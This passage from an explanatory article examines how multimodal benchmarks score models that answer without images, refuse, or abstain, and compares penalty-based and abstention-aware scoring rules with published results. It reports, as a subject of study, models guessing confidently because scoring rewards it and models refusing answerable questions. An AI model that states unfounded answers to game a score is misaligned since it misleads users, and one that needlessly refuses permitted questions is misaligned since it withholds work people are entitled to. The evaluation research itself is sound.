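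Some of the accuracy that models keep without images comes from lucky guessing. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, has 430 yes/no questions. On these, a model that scored 80% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep 63% of its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues also named the benchmark in their prompts, and found that this raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on the two benchmarks where they tested it. They ran the OpenAI model at high reasoning effort with images and at medium effort without them, because high effort sometimes led to endless loops. The comparison for that model therefore changed the reasoning effort as well as the image, though they found no significant difference between the two effort settings on selected datasets.

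Asadi and colleagues report neither the number of refusals nor how they scored replies that didn't choose an option. Most of their prompts told the model to select exactly one answer, which probably kept refusals rare. If they counted refusals as errors, the refusals lower the mirage score and make a benchmark look more dependent on its images than it is.

For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues also give the number of questions each model got right without images. The table shows the accuracies without images, calculated from these counts, and the share of each model's accuracy that remained without images. The last column gives each model's accuracy with images on the questions left after the cleaning procedure described below.

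| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 39.1% |
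| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 72.8% |

Asadi and colleagues state that accuracy without images always exceeded the amount the images added, but there are two exceptions in their own counts, both for Gemini 3 Pro. It got 32.1% of the MicroVQA questions right without images, and the images added 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it got 37.9% right without images, and the images added 39.9 points.

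Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on every benchmark with images and lowest without them. It may rely more on images than the others, or it may have refused more often without them. Counting its refusals would help distinguish these explanations.

### Telling the model to guess

Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of removing the image. In one, they gave GPT-5.1 the usual prompt without the image. In the other, they added a warning that the image had been removed and an instruction to make a best guess and give a reason. Accuracy was lower with the warning on all three benchmarks. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better without the warning in 23, worse in five and equally well in two. If the warning made no difference, a split that uneven would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries.

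Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as though it has an image, but not when it is told to guess without one. Refusals could be a simpler explanation for at least part of the drop in accuracy. A model told that the image is missing may decline some questions despite the instruction to guess, and each refusal would lower its accuracy if it counted as an error. Without refusal counts, we can't tell how much of the drop this explains.

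In either case, the result is a reason to be cautious about forced-guess probes. If the instruction to guess lowers accuracy, the probe underestimates how well the model could do without the image, and imputation then somewhat overstates the image's effect.

### Removing questions that models can answer without the image

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a procedure meant to limit a benchmark to questions that need the image. The evaluator first runs all the candidate models without images and removes every question that at least one of them got right. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. Asadi and colleagues applied B-Clean to the three models in the table.

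| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 77.0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 74.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 75.3% |

Many of the removed questions may need their images. If three models guessed independently and at random on questions with five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of them (1 − 0.8³). B-Clean would then remove almost half of the benchmark, even though the text gave no help.

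The models' rankings changed on two of the benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 was eight points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro before the cleaning and one point (about five questions) behind it afterwards. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 went from 0.4 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.0 points (about ten questions) ahead. Gaps this small could be chance unless the two models gave the same result on nearly every question. That GPT-5.1 lost its eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is more interesting than the new order.

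On MicroVQA the order stayed the same, but all three models fell to between 15% and 23%. Its questions have up to five options, and on 240 questions with five options, none of these scores differs reliably from the 20% expected from blind guessing. The cleaned set contains the questions that no model got right without the image, and the models seem unable to answer most of them with the image either. Some may be very hard, and others may have a wrong answer in the key. Either way, the cleaned set is little help in judging which model sees best.

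### How refusals distort the cleaned set

B-Clean removes a question only if a model answers it correctly without the image. A refusal therefore leaves the question in, even if the text was enough to answer it. If every candidate model refuses every question without its image, B-Clean removes nothing.

This can also favour the model that refuses. In an invented benchmark, 60 questions can be answered from the text and 40 need the image. Models A and B are equally good. Each can solve 45 of the 60 text questions, including 35 that both can solve, and 20 of the other 40 when given the images. Neither makes any lucky guesses.

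If both models answer without the images, they solve 55 different text questions between them, and B-Clean removes all 55. Each model gets 20 of the remaining 45 questions right, so both score 44%.

Now suppose that B refuses whenever the image is missing. B-Clean removes only the 45 questions that A solved. The remaining 55 include ten text questions that B can solve and A can't. With the images restored, A gets 20 right (36%) and B gets 30 right (55%), an 18-point lead that comes entirely from B's refusals.

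Gemini 3 Pro is the model to check for this advantage, since it had the fewest correct answers without images and ranked first on all three cleaned sets. But its lead over the second-placed model shrank on every benchmark after cleaning, from 5.3 points to 1.1 on MicroVQA and by less than a point on the other two. Any benefit it got from refusing was too small to widen its lead.

The size of the problem also depends on how well a model chooses which questions to refuse. GPT-5 mini refused 524 of Xun and colleagues' questions without images, so a B-Clean filter using GPT-5 mini alone would keep them all. At the 24.5% accuracy it reached when forced to guess, it would have got about 128 of them right. Random guessing would account for about 105 of those, leaving only about 23 that it might have solved from the text. A model that refuses indiscriminately could leave far more such questions in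 the benchmark.

Evaluators can reduce this bias by asking every refused question again, with permission to guess, before they filter. The instruction to guess may lower accuracy, so the filter will still miss some questions that can be answered from the text alone. B-Clean also has an optional step that trains a text-only model on the removed questions and the benchmark's training set, if it has one, and then removes any remaining questions that model answers correctly. Asadi and colleagues skipped this step, but their other results suggest it could find many more such questions. They trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the images. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

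## Scoring rules that give credit for a justified refusal

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. If a right answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, answering scores p points on average and refusing scores zero. Guessing therefore gives a higher average score than refusing whenever p is above zero, even if the image is missing and the model picks an answer choice at random.

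Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong scoring helps explain why models state falsehoods so confidently. They prove that under such scoring a refusal is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. They add that if two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will score higher on every such benchmark than the one that admits when it is unsure. Developers who tune and choose models by their benchmark scores will therefore tend to favour the model that guesses.

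Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and a refusal may score lower under its rubric than a fair reply with some invented facts. Kalai and colleagues conclude that extra tests for hallucination will achieve little while the main benchmarks reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and adds that the people whose preferences guide training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

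The incentive is clear, but its effect on current models is harder to establish. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) considers the objection that honesty training has already made models more willing to abstain, without any change to the benchmarks. It cites in reply a finding that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. That average comes from only two pairs of models, so it is weak evidence that benchmarks have to change. If training alone brought the error rate below 10% on a suitable test of unanswerable questions, Ravikumar would drop the claim that benchmarks must change.

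### A penalty for wrong answers

The simplest remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. If a wrong answer loses c points and a refusal still scores zero, answering earns on average

p − c(1 − p),

which is above zero only when

p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. A penalty of 3 raises the required probability of being right to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. On questions with five options, a penalty of 0.25 sets the threshold at 20%, so a blind guess gains nothing on average.

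Kalai and colleagues instead start from a threshold, t. They propose stating in the prompt that the model should answer only if its confidence is above t, and that a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points. (They give the penalty for 75% as 2, but their formula gives 3.) Some national exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties and explained them to candidates. Ravikumar traces the threshold to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input.

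Whitehead and colleagues introduced a score of this kind for questions about images and called it effective reliability. When answers are simply right or wrong, it is

(C − cW) / N,

where C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and N the number of questions. VQA v2 also gives partial credit, and only answers with no credit at all receive the penalty. The table shows the results, multiplied by 100, for CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four systems they tested. The selector is their trained function for estimating whether an answer is right.

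| Penalty | Answers everything | Refuses when its own probability is low | Refuses when the selector's estimate is low | Coverage with the selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.7 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 79.1% |
| 10 | −153.3 | 21.9 | 25.9 | 39.6% |
| 100 | −2,162.8 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 11.4% |

If CLIP-ViL refused exactly the questions it would get wrong, it would score 70.0 at every penalty, the same as its ordinary accuracy. At a penalty of 100, the best real version scored 8.0, because avoiding a few mistakes meant refusing most of the questions it could have answered correctly.

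High penalties also magnify the effect of errors in the answer key, since a right answer marked wrong loses 1 + c points. Whitehead and colleagues therefore reread the answers marked wrong at a penalty of 100. Most were wrong, and removing the unfair penalties changed the scores slightly but not the rankings.

### The penalty at which two models change places

Two models tie when C1 − cW1 = C2 − cW2, which gives

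c = (C1 − C2) / (W1 − W2).

In the mathematics runs with figures, o4-mini gave 46 more correct answers than o3 but also 48 more wrong ones, so o3 scores higher once the penalty per wrong answer exceeds about 0.96. GPT-4.1 gave 24 more correct answers than Grok 4 but 157 more wrong ones, so Grok 4 scores higher once the penalty exceeds 0.15. The table shows the effective reliability of all six models, again multiplied by 100.

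| Model | No penalty | Penalty 0.25 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 57.6 | 49.7 | 26.0 | −37.3 |
| o3 | 53.5 | 46.7 | 26.2 | −28.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.7 | 32.3 | 1.1 | −82.3 |
| Grok 4 | 40.6 | 33.7 | 12.9 | −42.6 |
| GPT-4o | 37.7 | 25.4 | −11.3 | −109.4 |
| Grok 2 Vision | 34.5 | 19.8 | −24.4 | −142.1 |

At a penalty of 1, o3 and o4-mini are practically level, while Grok 4 is almost 12 points ahead of GPT-4.1. At a penalty of 3, a model that refused every question would score zero and beat all six. A model scores above zero only if its conditional accuracy is above the threshold, which is 50% at a penalty of 1 and 75% at a penalty of 3. With a conditional accuracy of 66%, o3 scores above zero at the lower penalty but below zero at the higher one.

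The two break-even penalties correspond to thresholds of 49% and 13%. These are also the values of g, the assumed chance that a refused question would have been answered correctly, at which the same pairs tied on imputed accuracy. The match follows from the algebra. If c = g / (1 − g), then

(C + gR) / N = g + (1 − g) × (C − cW) / N,

so the two scores always rank models in the same order. Giving refusals partial credit and penalising wrong answers are therefore two ways of writing the same ranking. They differ in what the evaluator has to justify, which is an estimate of the model's ability in one case and the cost of a mistake in the other. Ravikumar makes the general point that if a refusal scores less than a right answer and at least as much as a wrong one, the ranking depends only on the threshold.

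The same formula applies to the SimpleVQA results, where Doubao-vision-pro-128k gave fewer correct answers than InternVL2.5-78B-MPO but left many more questions unattempted. Doubao scores higher than InternVL once the penalty exceeds about 0.62.

Ravikumar rescored eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA, a text-only test of short factual questions. GPT-4o came second on accuracy but sixth with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions and answered 5.1% of the total correctly. At a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet came first after declining 75% of the questions. All eight models scored below zero at both penalties, so a model that refused every question would have ranked first with a score of zero. Ravikumar accepts that refusing everything is the right decision under those penalties but says it is useless as a measure of ability. Newer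 models often have the same problem, and Ravikumar notes that only three of 36 models scored above zero on AA-Omniscience, a 2025 knowledge benchmark with a penalty of 1.

### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how a model performs at every confidence threshold, whereas a penalty sets only one. Risk is the share of answered questions that the model gets wrong, or one minus its conditional accuracy. To draw the curve, an evaluator first counts only the model's most confident answers, then gradually lowers the threshold to include the rest. Coverage rises at each step, and risk usually rises with it. The area under the curve summarises performance across all thresholds, and a smaller area is better.

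Whitehead and colleagues also report the highest coverage possible at a given risk. At 1% risk, CLIP-ViL could answer 6.8% of the questions using its own probabilities and 15.7% using the selector. At 20% risk, the two methods were almost equal, at 82.3% and 82.7%. Higher accuracy didn't guarantee higher coverage at low risk. CLIP-ViL was 2.5 points more accurate than ViLBERT, another of the systems, but ViLBERT could answer slightly more questions at 1% risk when both models used their own probabilities.

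The curve requires a confidence estimate for every question. A model that returns only an answer or a refusal produces a single point. Ravikumar's method of rescoring fixed replies at several penalties has the same limit. It shows how the existing replies would rank, but not which questions the model would have refused under a stricter rule.

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reports the area under the curve and an "abstention calibration error," which is the gap between the model's refusal rate and the rate in human annotations, averaged across four levels of damage to the input. A score of zero means the rates match, but the model could still refuse different questions than people would.

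### Tests that mix answerable and unanswerable questions

Under a simple penalty, a justified refusal avoids a loss but earns nothing. An evaluator who knows which questions are unanswerable can also give it a point. If q is the chance that the question is unanswerable, the model should then answer only when

p > (c + q) / (1 + c).

Even without a penalty, refusing is the better choice when the chance that the question is unanswerable is higher than the chance that the answer is right.

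Evaluators can also score refusals separately. Refusal recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses to answer. Refusal precision is the share of its refusals that are justified. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either is low.

A hypothetical test has 50 answerable questions, each with an unanswerable twin. Model A gets 40 of the answerable questions right and five wrong, and refuses the other five. It also refuses 25 of the unanswerable twins. In 20 pairs, it answers the answerable question correctly and refuses the twin. Model B refuses all 100 questions, while Model C answers all 100 and gets 42 of the answerable ones right.

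| Score | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal recall | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Refusal precision | 83% | 50% | Undefined |
| F1 | 63% | 67% | 0% |
| Correct answers plus justified refusals | 65% | 50% | 42% |
| Dual accuracy | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| TRAPSBench's calibration score | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |

Model B wins on both recall and F1, even though F1 is supposed to balance recall against precision. Its F1 depends entirely on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If that share were 90%, its F1 would be 95%.

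Simple averages have a similar weakness. In the UNK-VQA results from *Dr. No*, the model lost most of its accuracy on answerable questions with the abstention prompt, and much less with sparse autoencoder steering. The prompt still scores higher on the simple average over answerable and unanswerable questions, at 50% to 41%, but steering scores higher on the harmonic mean, which *Dr. No* uses, at 39% to 11%.

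Dual accuracy, the main score in MM-UPD, counts a pair as correct only if the model solves the standard question and declines the unsolvable version. Miyai and colleagues also keep MMBench's rule that the model must succeed with every ordering of the options. A model that always refuses or never refuses scores zero. The drawback of pairing is that every unanswerable question needs a suitable answerable counterpart.

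Pramono and colleagues designed the score in the last row for TRAPSBench, their set of paired physics videos. They call it the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score and define it as

accuracy × max(0, refusal recall − false refusal rate).

Accuracy here is strict accuracy on the answerable questions, and the false refusal rate is the share of those questions that the model refuses. Model A scores 0.80 × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.32. A model that refuses answerable and unanswerable questions at the same rate scores zero, even if it never refuses and gets every answerable question right.

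On one set of false-premise questions with the guided prompt, Qwen3-VL 8B would score 0.328 if accuracy were multiplied by refusal recall alone. Subtracting false refusals lowers the score to 0.208, because the model also refused 29.1% of the answerable questions. The formula is arguably too harsh here, because each false refusal counts twice, once as a missing correct answer and once in the subtraction.

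Unlike dual accuracy, this score doesn't require success on both halves of a pair, but both scores penalise reversals. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked which colour landed face up on a die. With the guided prompt, it answered "I don't know" for the video that contained the answer and "Blue" for the video that didn't.

### What the scores show for recent models

The next table compares dual accuracy with ordinary accuracy for two models on MM-UPD. Ordinary accuracy comes from a prompt that asks directly for an option letter. The instruction in the last column tells the model which reply to give if the question is unsolvable.

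| Why the twin is unsolvable | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Dual accuracy, no instruction | Dual accuracy, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right option missing | GPT-4o | 83.2% | 45.6% | 59.3% |
| Right option missing | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.7% | 32.2% | 58.5% |
| Unrelated options | GPT-4o | 80.5% | 56.1% | 68.0% |
| Unrelated options | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.9% | 46.1% | 70.4% |
| Unrelated image | GPT-4o | 76.4% | 65.2% | 66.0% |
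| Unrelated image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.3% | 71.1% | 79.5% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, released in 2025, has higher ordinary accuracy than GPT-4o throughout, but without the instruction GPT-4o has higher dual accuracy in two of the three tasks. With the instruction, Qwen nearly matches GPT-4o in the first task and exceeds it in the second. Some other models do far worse, such as LLaVA-OneVision 7B, which has 86.0% ordinary accuracy on the questions with a missing option but only 4.5% dual accuracy without the instruction. Across all the models, Miyai and colleagues found little correlation between ordinary accuracy and MM-UPD scores.

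TRAPSBench includes newer models. Its published calibration scores are averages over four sets of questions, so they differ slightly from the scores you get by applying the formula to a model's overall rates.

| Model | Accuracy, standard prompt | Calibration score, standard | Calibration score, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 0.292 | 0.467 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 70% | 0.246 | 0.441 |
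| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 0.199 | 0.564 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47% | 0.160 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% | 0.126 | 0.447 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% | 0.018 | 0.224 |

With the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best calibration score of the 16 models but ranked 13th in accuracy. With the guided prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a low reasoning budget had the best score, 0.568. Gemma's score rose only slightly because the guided prompt also made it refuse many answerable questions.

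*Knowing When Not to Answer* scores models with a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect performance and about 0 for chance performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average on the exam and document questions, at 0.344, compared with an estimated 0.83 for human experts. Models from 2025 were therefore far from reliable at deciding when to answer these questions.

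### Objections and replies

How much to penalise a wrong answer is a value judgement. Misreading a medicine label usually does more harm than misidentifying a film, and Whitehead and colleagues say that the right penalty depends on how people will use the system. Setting no penalty is also a judgement, because it treats a wrong answer as no worse than a refusal. Ravikumar's solution is to publish the ranking for a range of penalties and let readers choose the one that suits their use.

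In the mathematics results, 12 of the 15 pairs of models keep the same order at every penalty, because one model in each pair has both more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Readers need to choose a penalty only to rank the other three pairs. Two of these pairs swap order at penalties of 0.15 and 0.96, and in the third, Grok 4 overtakes o4-mini at about 4.4.

Telling models the scoring rule also changes how they behave, so an evaluator may end up measuring the effect of the prompt. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, the stern warning made Sonnet 4.5 refuse far more of the unanswerable exam questions. Sonnet gave about three fewer correct answers and about 110 fewer wrong ones, so its score would improve at any penalty above roughly 0.03 points per wrong answer. Users whose own prompts include the warning would benefit, but the result doesn't describe the model without it. An evaluator can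 report results with and without the warning.

Keeping the rule secret would be worse, because models would lose points for misjudging a threshold they were never given. Kalai and colleagues argue that with a hidden threshold, no model can be best in general unless it is always right. Stating the thresholds also lets evaluators test whether a model adjusts its answers to each one. A model told to answer only above 90% confidence should be wrong on fewer than 10% of the questions it answers. The warning given to Sonnet described consequences in words, so Sonnet's result doesn't show that models can follow a numerical threshold. Kalai and colleagues leave that question open.

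Another objection is that a well-judged guess can be useful. A doctor might want to hear the most likely diagnosis even at 40% confidence, if the model states that confidence. A penalty discourages only guesses below its confidence threshold, so a low penalty suits such uses. A fuller solution is to ask for a confidence with each answer and calculate the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better. A wrong answer scores 0.16 at 40% confidence but 0.81 at 90%, and a model gets the lowest average score by stating its true chance of being right.

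Ravikumar recommends reporting a score like this next to the penalised one, together with coverage. A model that answers only when its confidence is high will tend to look well calibrated, and one that never answers has no Brier score. Ravikumar also limits the proposal to questions with discrete answers, because a long reply can express high confidence in one sentence and uncertainty in the next.

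Models with similar composite scores can make different kinds of errors. With the guided prompt, GPT-5 Pro and Qwen3-VL Think have almost the same calibration score on TRAPSBench, 0.447 and 0.446. GPT-5 Pro answered 71% of the answerable questions correctly and refused 64% of the unanswerable ones. Qwen answered 65% correctly and refused 74%, but it also refused 5.5% of the answerable questions, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5 Pro. Someone might prefer Qwen to limit invented answers or GPT-5 Pro to get more correct ones.

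A composite score can also make a model's refusals look random when they aren't. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B worked with a verifier on the exam questions in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, its correlation score was slightly below zero for every prompt. Yet with the standard prompt, this system refused 56% of the unanswerable questions and about 29% of the answerable ones. The score was low largely because the system answered many answerable questions wrong, and the score counts those errors too.

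The remedy is to publish the components of a composite score alongside it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends tracking unwarranted answers, avoidable refusals and coverage. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) also counts the correct answers that a method loses by refusing. In one of its comparisons, the strictest setting lost no correct answers and correctly refused 61.9% of the unsolvable questions. A looser setting correctly refused 74.1% but lost eight correct answers, while accuracy on the standard questions fell only from 87.2% to 87.1%.
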